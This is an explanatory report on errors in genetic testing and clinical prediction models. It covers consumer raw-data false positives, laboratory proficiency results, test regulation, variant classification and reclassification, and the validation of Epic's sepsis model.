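False positives are common when people use consumer genetic data for purposes the company did not check it for. Many consumer tests use a SNP chip, which examines selected positions instead of reading whole genes. Companies report some of the results and let customers download the rest as raw data, usually with a warning that it has not been validated for medical use. Other companies' websites interpret these files.

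Tandy-Connor and colleagues searched Ambry's records from 2014 to 2016 for patients whose doctors had asked the laboratory to check a variant from consumer raw data. They found 49. Of the 43 variant findings in their table of results, Ambry confirmed 26 and could not find the other 17, or 40%. The overall figure conceals a sharp split:

| Variant reported in the raw data | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
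|---|---|---|
| The three Ashkenazi BRCA variants | 13 | 0 |
| Other disease-causing BRCA variants | 0 | 8 |
| Common, harmless BRCA variants | 4 | 0 |
| The most common cystic fibrosis variant | 4 | 0 |
| One well-known variant in CHEK2, a cancer gene | 2 | 2 |
| One variant in TP53, a cancer gene | 0 | 3 |
| All others | 3 | 4 |

The chips did well on common variants and badly on rare ones. Chip software sorts people into groups by the strength of a light signal, and it needs examples of carriers to locate their group. For rare variants, it has few examples or none. Rarity also lowers the positive predictive value, as in any screening. *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* recommends better probes and positive controls, among other remedies, and notes that many companies already apply extra checks to the variants they report directly. The thousands of other variants in the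 raw file don't get those checks.

The 40% applies only to findings that were alarming enough for a patient to show a doctor and that the doctor thought worth checking, so it is not the error rate for all raw data. Harmless or common findings, which chips read well, are seldom sent for confirmation. The sample also leaves out people who acted on a finding without telling a doctor. In 26 of the 49 cases, Ambry had only a transcription of the finding on an order form or in a clinic note, so copying mistakes may account for some of the mismatches. Ambry also has a financial interest in the result because it sells confirmation tests.

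Smaller studies had similar results. Murphy reported that Invitae could not confirm a BRCA variant in nearly half of 102 people who had received a positive result from a mail-in test or an online analysis service. In *Test-takers' perspectives on consumer genetic testing for hereditary cancer risk*, three of the 30 people interviewed had received positive results after sending 23andMe raw data to an interpretation service called Promethease, and clinical tests showed that all three results were false. These groups were not random samples of customers either, so none of the studies gives the error rate for customers in general, but they are good evidence that a rare, alarming finding in a raw file is too unreliable to act on. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* describes a woman who had a date for breast surgery before a National Health Service test showed that she did not have the BRCA1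 variant.

### How laboratories did on the same DNA

A clinical laboratory should do much better than a raw data file, and external quality assessment is one way to check whether it does. An outside body sends laboratories the same material and compares their answers. EMQN and GenQA's *2025 External Quality Assessment for Next Generation Sequencing (Germline SNVs and indels)* reports the results of one such exercise, in which 376 laboratories analyzed the same DNA sample with their usual methods. Each returned a list of variants and a list of the regions it had examined. Laboratories could submit several datasets, and 540 remained after they withdrew some from scoring, for example because a method was still in development.

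The score combined a laboratory's sensitivity to real variants with its precision, the share of its reported variants that were real:

F-score = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision)

Of the 540 datasets, 510 scored above the 90% pass mark, and 440 scored above 99%. The share rated poor fell from 8% the year before to 5.5%.

These are good results for an easy part of the work. The pass mark is lenient, since a laboratory that reported no false variants could miss 18% of the real ones and still pass. Only single-letter variants in easy-to-read parts of the genome counted toward the score. Short insertions and deletions did not count, and the exercise did not cover inversions at all, so Invitae's test could have earned a top score throughout the 11 months when it could not detect the Boland inversion.

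EMQN and GenQA normally work out the right answers from the participants' results, accepting a variant when more than two-thirds of the relevant datasets agree on it. This time the sample was reference DNA that other scientists had already studied thoroughly, so the organizers could check whether the majority was right. They decided not to count 673 apparent misses, because at least 80% of them were real variants that only a minority of laboratories had detected. In many cases, the AI-based variant caller DeepVariant had found the variant and DRAGEN, a widely sold alternative, had not. But DeepVariant's developers had trained it on this sample, so its advantage may be smaller on a patient's DNA.

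The submissions also contained mistakes that would matter in a clinic. Many region lists included stretches where the laboratory had not looked for variants. A doctor with such a list would assume those stretches were normal. Five laboratories appealed because they had uploaded the wrong file. Three others had selected the wrong version of the reference genome, which makes correct variants look wrong because positions are numbered differently in the two versions.

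### What to read in a report, and when to use a second method

When a genetic test result is negative, the most useful part of the report is the "methods" or "limitations" section, which usually follows the result in smaller type. There, a reader can check first whether the laboratory read the whole gene or only certain variants, and then which types of change the test could detect: single-letter changes, short insertions and deletions, missing or duplicated segments, and rearrangements such as inversions. A test can cover every letter of MSH2's coding sequence and still be unable to detect the Boland inversion.

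The report should also give the minimum coverage and name any regions that fell below it. If it gives only an average, the doctor can ask the laboratory for the coverage of the gene that matters most. The type of sample can also matter. GeneDx warns of false negatives after a bone marrow transplant, when a patient's blood cells carry the donor's DNA.

A relative's result is especially valuable. If a mother has a known variant, her daughter's doctor should give the laboratory its exact name and ask whether the test can detect it. The laboratory can run the mother's DNA alongside the daughter's as a positive control for that variant. When a family has a strong history of disease but no known variant, it is usually best to start by testing a relative who has had the disease, because a healthy person's negative result is hard to interpret while the family's variant is unknown.

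A second method is worth using when a positive result comes from consumer raw data, when the variant lies in a region that is hard to read, or when a result conflicts with the family history or another laboratory's finding. The second method should be prone to different errors than the first. Repeating Invitae's test, for example, would have produced the same false negative. Sanger sequencing, an older technique that reads one chosen stretch of DNA at a time, is a common choice for a single-letter variant. For the inversion, GeneDx repeats the amplification, on a separate preparation of the DNA if possible. Using a separate preparation can catch a mix-up that happened after the DNA was extracted, but catching a mislabeled tube requires a fresh sample from the patient.

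In the EMQN and GenQA exercise, the share of datasets from laboratories that confirm results by a second method fell from 66.3% in 2023 to 53.6% in 2025. This change may do little harm for clear, well-covered single-letter variants. Routine confirmation guards only against false positives. Laboratories confirm the variants they have found, so confirmation cannot help a patient whose variant they missed.

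### The rules for laboratory-developed tests

Many genetic tests are laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying as a kit. In the United States they come under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. According to National Law Review's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations, Signaling Potential Modernization* (2026), the main requirements for a laboratory are a certificate, an adequate quality control program and qualified staff. The laboratory generally does not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to offer the test.

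In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have treated most of these tests as medical devices, subject to review before sale, quality system requirements and reports of harm. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on March 31, 2025. The FDA did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), and restored the old wording on September 19, 2025. AABB had opposed the rule as costly and harmful to innovation.

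FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates about $3.7 billion a year in lost benefits and about $1.4 billion in saved costs. Their ranges overlap, and neither figure includes any effect on innovation, so they don't settle the argument. The Invitae case doesn't settle it either. A review before sale would not by itself have caught a fault introduced by a later change, although rules on how laboratories control changes might have. Eric Topol, a geneticist, told Gizmodo that such tests had "little to no regulatory oversight", but he doubted that more oversight would have helped.

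The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP, 2026) argues that CLIA, accreditation and staff qualifications already produce high-quality tests, and cites excellent results in outside assessments. Those assessments cover commonly tested targets, so they are weaker evidence about rare variants.

The American rules may change again. In July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on how laboratories should validate their own tests, how they use AI to interpret results, and "data-only" businesses, which interpret genetic data without handling samples. Mondaq's *The Future Of Lab Compliance* (2026) notes that the request changes no requirement yet. ADLM (2026), an association of laboratory professionals, wants AI tools to meet the same validation and monitoring standards as other tests. In October, ADLM (2026) opposed a CMS proposal to stop requiring board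 certification for doctoral scientists who direct laboratories that do complex tests.

A bill in Congress, the Enhancing CLIA Act, would keep lab-developed tests under CMS. According to ARUP Laboratories' *Clinical Labs Review Proposed Legislation To Modernize Oversight of Lab-Developed Tests* (2026), the bill would also create a public database of the tests' performance and require laboratories to report errors that cause serious harm. Software that a company sells to laboratories can still fall under the FDA's device rules, even though a laboratory's own test generally does not.

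The European Union regulates diagnostic tests, including their software, under its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. According to Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR*, a hospital or other health institution that makes a test for its own use is exempt from most of the requirements if no equivalent test with a CE mark (which shows conformity with EU rules) meets its patients' needs. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the conditions for this exemption. Institutions could then transfer their tests to one another when necessary for public health, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. EFLM, the European federation of laboratory medicine, blames the current regulation for the loss of thousands of tests, particularly those for rare diseases.

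The EU's AI Act also covers diagnostic software that uses AI, and would place most of it in the high-risk category, which carries additional duties. The same December proposal would remove those duties. In *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, Simmons & Simmons expected the proposal to be adopted between the summer of 2026 and the second quarter of 2027, so a European laboratory planning to buy or build such software should check which version of the rules is in force.

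## Checking what a genetic variant is said to mean

After a laboratory correctly detects a variant, specialists have to decide whether it causes disease. A person's genome differs from the reference sequence in about 5 million places, and nearly all of these differences are harmless. If the specialists decide wrongly, the variant in the report is still real, so repeating the test won't reveal the mistake.

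### Five classes and a score

American and British laboratories sort variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing). The scheme comes from *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, which Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) wrote for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology. Richards and colleagues defined "likely" as more than 90% certain and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. A few "likely pathogenic" variants will therefore turn out to be harmless even if everyone follows the rules. A variant is of uncertain significance when the evidence does not show whether it causes disease. Under the guidelines, doctors should not base decisions on such a variant.

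British laboratories add up points for each piece of evidence, under rules set out by Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024*. These are the main kinds of evidence, with typical points:

| Evidence | Suggests the variant causes disease | Suggests it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | It cuts the protein short, in a gene where losing the protein causes disease: up to 8 | It leaves the protein unchanged: −1 |
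| Frequency | A large population database does not contain it: 2 | It is too common to cause the disease: −4 |
| Other people | Two or more unrelated patients with the same rare disease have it: 2 | Healthy adults have it, though the disease should have appeared early in life: −4 |
| Family | Relatives with the disease have it too: 1 or more | Relatives with the disease lack it: up to −4 |
| Experiments | The altered protein works badly: up to 4 | The altered protein works normally: up to −4 |
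| Software prediction | Damage is likely: 1 | Damage is unlikely: −1 |

The point system is a simplified form of Bayes' theorem, in which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the variant causes disease. A score of 0 represents a 10% chance and a score of 6 a 90% chance. Six points raise the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, so each point roughly doubles them. The last column below is calculated this way.

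| Score | Class | Implied chance that it causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | Over 99% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90% to 99% |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance | 10% to 81% |
| −1 to −5 | Likely benign | 5% to 0.3% |
| −6 or less | Benign | Under 0.2% |

A variant normally needs at least two pieces of evidence to leave the uncertain class. A variant that cuts a protein short can score 8 on that fact alone and still count as uncertain.

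Richards and colleagues considered a points system in 2013. Most of the specialists they consulted liked the idea, but the group rejected it because they thought points implied more exact knowledge than anyone had. That is still a fair objection to the percentages above, but a score does show how close a variant is to the boundary between classes. The method of combining evidence can also change a variant's class. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied the points to 6,606 already classified variants, and 299 of them (4.5%) changed class, including 43 that went from pathogenic to uncertain.

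An uncertain variant with a score of 5 is far more suspicious than one with a score of 0, but specialists disagree about how much of this to tell the doctor. In the ACMG statement *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) want reports to label uncertain variants as low, mid or high, so that clinicians can concentrate on the few that matter. The British guidelines allow laboratories to use such labels internally but not in the report, and they warn of the harm done when people misread an uncertain result as a diagnosis.

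### How a frequency finding changes the class

Suppose a man has an inherited disease of the heart muscle, and a laboratory finds that he has a variant that changes one amino acid, a building block of the protein. The variant is absent from the population database. Two unrelated patients in the literature had the same variant and disease. In the man's family, the disease has followed the variant through three parent-to-child transmissions, which would happen by chance one time in eight. A prediction program also rates the change as damaging.

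A year later, a larger database shows that 1 in 500 people in the man's ancestry group carry the variant.

| Evidence | First report | After the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2 | −4 |
| Two other patients | 2 | 0 |
| Family | 1 | 1 |
| Software prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6, likely pathogenic | −2, likely benign |

To see why the frequency counts so heavily, assume that the disease affects 1 in 2,000 people and that at least half of those who carry a disease-causing variant become ill. If this variant caused the disease, it would make at least 1 in 1,000 people in the group ill, twice as many as have the disease for any reason. The two other patients also no longer count as evidence, because a variant this common will turn up in some patients by coincidence. A laboratory that still counted them would get a total of 0 and call the variant uncertain, and an uncertain result would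 also be too weak a basis for treating the man's relatives.

The first laboratory followed the rules, but the database may have included few people from its patient's ancestry group. If it included only 500, there would be about a 37% chance that none of them carried a variant found in 1 in 500 people in that group. With 20,000, it would almost certainly include a carrier. Mighton and colleagues report that people from ancestry groups with little representation in genetic research get uncertain results more often and diagnoses less often.

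### A wrong database entry: the Mayo Clinic family

Laboratories also look up what others have concluded about a variant. Richards and colleagues warned that disease databases often contain wrong classifications, because many of them do not review the evidence behind an entry.

One family learned of such an error only after surgery. A 13-year-old boy had died in his sleep, and heart monitoring then showed an irregularity in his younger brother. A genetic test of the brother found a variant associated with long QT syndrome, a disorder of the heart's electrical activity that can cause sudden death. More than 20 relatives also tested positive for it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *One family's story of misdiagnosis reveals harsh reality*, surgeons implanted a defibrillator in the brother, and it gave him two painful shocks.

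The family went to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota for a second opinion. Heart tests there showed no long QT syndrome in the brother or the other relatives. Begley (2016) reported in *Genetic testing fumbles, revealing 'dark side' of precision medicine* that the testing company had relied on a database that listed the variant as the cause of a serious disorder. The Mayo team, led by the cardiologist Michael Ackerman, checked the variant against a more modern database and concluded that it was harmless. They published the case in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings*.

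The team also found a more likely cause of the boy's death, a variant in the gene for desmin, a protein in heart muscle. Nobody else in the family had the variant, so testing the brother could not have found it. The Mayo authors criticized the practice of testing a healthy relative in place of the person who was ill or had died.

Ackerman said that about 40% of patients who came to Mayo with a genetic diagnosis of long QT syndrome turned out not to have it. People with doubtful diagnoses are more likely to seek a second opinion, so the figure for all such diagnoses is probably lower. Examining the heart was a simple way to check the laboratory's conclusion, and in this family the results contradicted it.

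Durkie and colleagues tell laboratories to use other people's evidence but to reach their own classification. ClinVar, a public archive funded by the US government in which laboratories post their classifications, holds more than 4 million different variants. Only one laboratory has submitted an entry for 78% of them, so a second opinion is often unavailable.

### A name that does not match the literature

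A search for evidence works only if the report and the literature use the same name for the variant. Older papers on Factor V Leiden, a common variant that raises the risk of blood clots, number the altered amino acid 506. The current standard numbers it 534 because it starts counting 28 positions earlier. According to the University of Manchester's *Study reveals worrying extent of imprecise gene and gene mutation naming*, conflicting names for this variant led doctors to misjudge patients' risk and choose the wrong treatment.

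*Universal Presence of Gene/Variant Nomenclature Errors in Journal Manuscript Submissions* (Lansdon, Porath and colleagues, *Clinical Chemistry*, 2026) reports a review of 52 manuscripts submitted to another journal, *Genetics in Medicine*, over two years. None fully followed the naming standards, and every one contained at least one error likely to make a variant harder to find.

Most of the errors were basic. Peter Freeman, the senior author, said in a Clinical Chemistry Podcast episode about the paper that half of the manuscripts gave no reference sequence, without which a position number has no fixed meaning. In 41%, the authors did not state which version of the reference genome they used. The journal had asked authors to run their variants through VariantValidator, a program Freeman develops that produces the standard name. Authors left wrong names in their manuscripts even after the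 program had given them the correct ones.

Software adds to the confusion. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward streamline variant classification* that annotation programs can give the same disease-causing variant different names.

The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it describes manuscripts before editing, judged against a strict standard, and some of the omissions would not have misled anyone. The researchers tested the effect on searches with only four published papers and three search tools. The university nevertheless announced that the findings partly explain why around 70% of rare diseases go undiagnosed, and LabMedica's *Study Reveals Widespread Errors in Gene Variant Naming* (2026) printed a similar figure beside the results. The study did not measure missed diagnoses, and Freeman himself said the consequences were hard to determine. Naming errors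 can still prevent a diagnosis, because a disease-causing variant may remain "uncertain" if a laboratory can't find a paper describing a second patient.

### The same evidence counted twice

A variant's score will be too weak if evidence is lost and too strong if the same evidence is counted twice. Richards and colleagues warned that the same patient often appears in several papers, because research groups collaborate or a family attends more than one hospital. Shared authors or institutions are the first clue that papers may describe the same patient.

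In the invented heart case, suppose the two patients in the literature were one man described twice. The evidence would be worth 1 point instead of 2, so the original total would fall from 6 to 5 and the variant would have been classified as uncertain from the start.

Duplication can also be less obvious. A prediction program may rate a change as damaging partly because it lies in a critical part of the protein. If a laboratory then awards separate points for the location, it may be counting the same fact twice. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, a study of a heart gene, tested capping the combined points for prediction and location at the level of one strong piece of evidence. The British guidelines also forbid awarding points for a software prediction about how cells will read a gene once a laboratory experiment has tested the same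 effect.

### A classification nobody updated

A variant classification that is correct when reported can be wrong a few years later. Andrew Stergachis and colleagues at the University of Washington examined the records of 5,158 patients seen at two genetics clinics in Seattle between 2015 and 2024. According to the Brotman Baty Institute's summary of the results, *Imprecision Medicine*, at least 1.6% of the variant classifications in those records were out of date compared with ClinVar. In 26 cases, the testing laboratory had posted a new classification in ClinVar but had never told the patient or the clinician.

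The 1.6% is a share of classifications, not of patients, and not every change would have affected treatment. The true share may well be higher, because the comparison could detect only posted changes. The clinics specialized in genetics, so a general practice with an old report in its files would probably do no better.

The study also found that the number of uncertain variants per diagnostic variant varied threefold by patients' self-reported race and more than 14-fold by the reason for the test.

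When laboratories reclassify an uncertain variant, they usually downgrade it, in 75% to 95% of cases according to Mighton and colleagues. But *Reclassifying variations of unknown significance in diseases affecting Saudi Arabia's population* describes a Riyadh hospital's recheck of 194 uncertain variants, which upgraded 65 to pathogenic or likely pathogenic and downgraded 39. Most of those variants had never appeared in other databases, and the researchers relied partly on software predictions, so some of the upgrades may not last. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an uncertain variant is harmless, especially in a little-studied population.

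A variant's classification may stay the same only because no one has rechecked it. In *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, 96.7% of variants kept their classification, largely because laboratories saw them only once during the study and did not analyze them again.

### What prediction programs estimate

Programs such as REVEL and AlphaMissense estimate whether swapping one amino acid for another would probably damage a protein. REVEL combines the scores of several older tools. AlphaMissense, a newer AI model, uses the protein's shape and how little the affected part has changed during evolution. If nearly every related species has the same amino acid at a given position, a change there is more likely to be harmful.

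A REVEL score does not measure a patient's chance of becoming ill. It does not account for the patient's symptoms or show how many carriers develop the disease or whether the gene is linked to the condition in question. British laboratories have told Durkie and colleagues that REVEL performs badly for some genes, including those in which variants cause disease by making the protein overactive.

A variant that clearly damages a gene can still be harmless. One BRCA1 variant disrupts a site that cells use to assemble the gene's instructions, and databases once listed it as disease-causing. It turned out to be benign because cells naturally make another working version of the protein that does not need the site.

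There is still disagreement about how much weight to give a prediction. ClinGen, an American consortium that reviews evidence on genes, has approved score thresholds at which a prediction can be given up to 4 points. The British guidelines allow only 1. They also give 2 points to a variant that is absent from the population database, so a 4-point prediction would bring any such variant to 6 points, or "likely pathogenic", without any evidence from patients or experiments. At 1 point, a prediction of damage can move a variant out of the uncertain class only if the variant already has 5 points.

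A new version of the American standard may give predictions more influence. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, gave specialists at clinical laboratories the same evidence on 30 variants. For 28 of them, more than 90% agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side. One variant with only predictive evidence scored 8, and all 25 who classified it called it likely pathogenic. Another scored −1, and all 26 called it likely benign as the rules required, but 11 said they disagreed with that result. Specialists can therefore give the same classification because they applied the same rule, even when some of them doubt the result. The organizers used the results to revise the draft, and a third pilot began on July 14, 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot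 Calculator UI News* (2026).

One way to improve predictions is to set the thresholds separately for each gene. *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance* did this with AlphaMissense for a single gene and combined the predictions with laboratory measurements of the altered proteins, worth between −2 and 4 points. Other research, such as *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification*, examines how adding the model's predictions changes the class of uncertain variants. Proving that the new class is right takes evidence from a source other than the model.

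A program gives a variant the same score regardless of the carrier's ancestry, but researchers test the program on variants that have already been reliably classified, and those come disproportionately from well-studied populations. The program could therefore be less accurate for other groups even if its overall accuracy is good.

Language models add a different risk because they can argue convincingly for a classification while citing a paper that does not exist or never mentions the variant. One invented patient could raise a score from 5 to 6. Whoever signs the report should open every cited paper, find the variant in it, and check that no patient is counted twice. Automated literature tools can also miss real evidence, which Freeman said happens often because authors write variant names in so many ways.

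### The case for automation

The best argument for automation is the amount of work. About a third of reports from tests that cover many genes include an uncertain variant, and no laboratory has enough staff to keep rereading the literature on every such variant. A program can compare every stored classification with ClinVar each night. It could have flagged the 26 cases in Seattle as soon as the laboratories posted their updates.

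Software also applies a rule the same way every time, though it could make the same mistake every time. In the pilot of the new standard, by contrast, specialists with the same evidence disagreed about a variant that deleted part of a protein. Sixteen called it likely pathogenic and ten called it uncertain.

Automation can correct old diagnoses and find missed ones. Reclassification reassesses a variant already in the report, while reanalysis searches the stored sequence data again and may find a variant that the report left out. The Jackson Laboratory's *Variant Classification and Reanalysis in Genomic Testing* (2025) recommends considering reanalysis when a patient develops new symptoms, when researchers connect a new gene with a disease, or when the laboratory improves its software. The Mayo team started with more than 100,000 variants, too many to review by hand, and found the desmin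 variant by comparing the dead boy's DNA with his parents'. Reanalysis cannot recover a variant that the original test failed to read.

It makes sense for software to flag a possible change to a variant's classification and for a specialist to decide whether to make it. If a program reclassified variants by itself, one bad entry in a shared database could alter many patients' records overnight.

### Rechecking an old report

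1. Find the original report, not a summary in the patient's notes. Copy the variant's full name, the reference sequence and the date.
2. Convert the name to the current standard with a tool such as VariantValidator, and keep the old name for searches.
3. Look up the variant in ClinVar under both names. Read the date and the evidence for each entry as well as the class, and check whether several entries rely on the same patients.
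4. Check how common the variant is in the latest population database, particularly among people of the patient's ancestry.
5. Ask the original laboratory whether it has changed the classification. If it hasn't, ask for a new review and send any new symptoms or family history.
6. If the answer is still uncertain, ask whether testing relatives would help. If a child has a severe condition and neither healthy parent has the variant, for example, that can be strong evidence against the variant's being harmless.
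7. Get the conclusion as a new written report. A ClinVar entry alone is not enough reason to start or stop treatment.

Mighton and colleagues give top priority to reclassified variants that leave the pathogenic or benign side, because nobody expects those results to change and patients may already have acted on them. Uncertain variants that move to either side come next, and a move from "likely pathogenic" to "pathogenic" is less urgent.

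### Who has to start

The ACMG calls reviewing old variants a shared responsibility of the laboratory, the clinician who ordered the test and the patient. Stergachis objects that a "shared responsibility is no one's responsibility". Some laboratories review old variants and notify every clinician on record, while others wait for someone to ask, according to *The impact of VUS reclassification on reproductive decision making*. Some accept requests only for a limited period, and some charge for them.

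Each party has a reason to expect another to act. The laboratory sees new evidence first and knows which of its reports contain the variant, but it may not have the patient's current address and usually isn't paid for the work. The clinician knows about new symptoms but may have hundreds of old reports and no way to know which ones have changed. The patient has the most at stake but is the least likely to read ClinVar. The ACMG's statement encourages laboratories to update their reports, but they don't have to follow it.

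The people who need the news may not be the laboratory's patients. *The impact of VUS reclassification on reproductive decision making* describes three children conceived with eggs from the same donor. All three had adrenoleukodystrophy, a serious inherited disease, and the same variant of uncertain significance. Their clinic notified the other two families only after one child died at age five, and the two remaining children then received treatment.

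The laboratory is in the best position to start, because only it can match a changed classification to all the reports it has issued. In the 26 Seattle cases, the laboratory had already done the scientific work and only needed to send a message. Until laboratories send updates reliably, a clinic should ask before choosing one whether it sends them, to whom and for how many years. The clinic also needs a named person to recheck important results on a set date, and patients should keep a copy of the full report because they may lose contact with both the clinic and the laboratory.

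## Testing a predictive or imaging model before it is used on patients

The programs that score genetic variants are machine-learning models, which learn their rules from examples instead of following steps a programmer wrote. Clinics use other models to warn of infections, read scans and predict who will miss an appointment. One man could find and fix the faulty code in PathLAN in 37 minutes, but reading the thousands of learned numbers in a model seldom shows whether it is right. A clinic therefore has to test the model on data from patients whose outcomes are known.

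Clinics usually first write down what the model is for, then test it on their own past records, run it on current patients without using the results to guide care, and finally let a few clinicians use it. Each step takes more effort than the last and can expose faults that earlier steps would miss.

### Stating the intended use

According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a clinic should first decide who will receive the output, when the model will run, what information will be available then, what action will follow and how staff will manage errors. These decisions determine what the clinic needs to test.

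*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, a model that examines microscope slides of lung cancer and estimates whether the tumor has a mutation in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of drug. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York already had a rapid laboratory test, which took about two days and used up some of the biopsy, and full sequencing, which took two to three weeks. EAGLE would let the laboratory skip the rapid test when the model's score was very low or very high. Sequencing would still follow, so the laboratory would discover most of the model's mistakes within weeks.

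The same model would need much stronger evidence if doctors were going to choose drugs by its score alone.

### Discrimination, calibration and thresholds

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

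Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the patients' ranking, and therefore the AUROC, would not change, but someone with a 12% risk of a heart attack would get a score of 6% and might not be offered a statin.

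Some scores are not probabilities. Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

The threshold is the score at which the software raises an alert. Lowering it catches more cases but produces more false alarms. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, a threshold of 9 caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of the alerts were correct. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18, which caught 69.4% of cases, with 19.5% of alerts correct. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm, so statistics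 alone can't settle the choice. Clinicians should make it before the final test, because a threshold picked afterward to fit the results will look better than it is.

Hospitals can't safely copy each other's thresholds. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked for the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four American health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

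### The same model where the disease is rarer

Suppose a model detects a condition with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A specialist hospital where 10% of patients have the condition is satisfied with the model, and a community hospital where 1% have it buys the same one. Each hospital runs the model on 10,000 patients.

| | Specialist hospital | Community hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
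| Correct alerts | 800 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 20 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 7.5% |
| False alarms per correct alert | 1.1 | 12.4 |

The model works as well as before, but the community hospital's staff have to check about 13 alerts to find one patient. The hospital gets fewer alerts in total, 1,070 instead of 1,700, so a manager who counts only alerts might think the model is less of a burden there. To get back to 47% correct alerts without missing more cases, the community hospital would need a specificity of 99.1%. Raising the threshold would increase the specificity, but the model would then miss more of the 100 patients.

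A model's sensitivity and specificity usually change when it is used at a new site, because the patients are different. That is the reason to test it on local records even when it has done well elsewhere.

### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) describes a later external validation by University of Michigan researchers, a test on patients the developer had not used. Across 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. At a threshold of 6, the model caught only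 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to who had sepsis and when. When another study found that alerts came late, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organization chooses its own threshold. That is a fair answer to a complaint about timing, but changing the threshold cannot fix a low AUROC.

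The first version also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. This is a shortcut, a clue that goes along with the right answer in past data but is of little use in practice, because a doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only the predictions made before treatment began.

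In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at the four health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct alerts, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model was better at every site, but in August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the first. Another 95, with 731 hospitals, had switched to the second. The meta-analysis found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. That was a reasonable defense of the current product, but it offered little reassurance to hospitals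 still using the old one.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the newer results. First, the four health systems were already showing doctors the second version's alerts, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that researchers then count as evidence of sepsis. The recorded sepsis rate did not change, which suggests this effect was small. Second, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour of a visit but had no blood count, which the model needs in that hour to give a reliable score. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, though an early warning would have had little time to help them.

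Some models do perform well at new sites. Duke Health's Sepsis Watch maintained an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites where it was new, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*.

### How a model fails without looking wrong

A score of 12 looks the same whether the model had good or bad data. Someone could spot the antibiotics shortcut in the list of inputs, but many other faults are harder to see.

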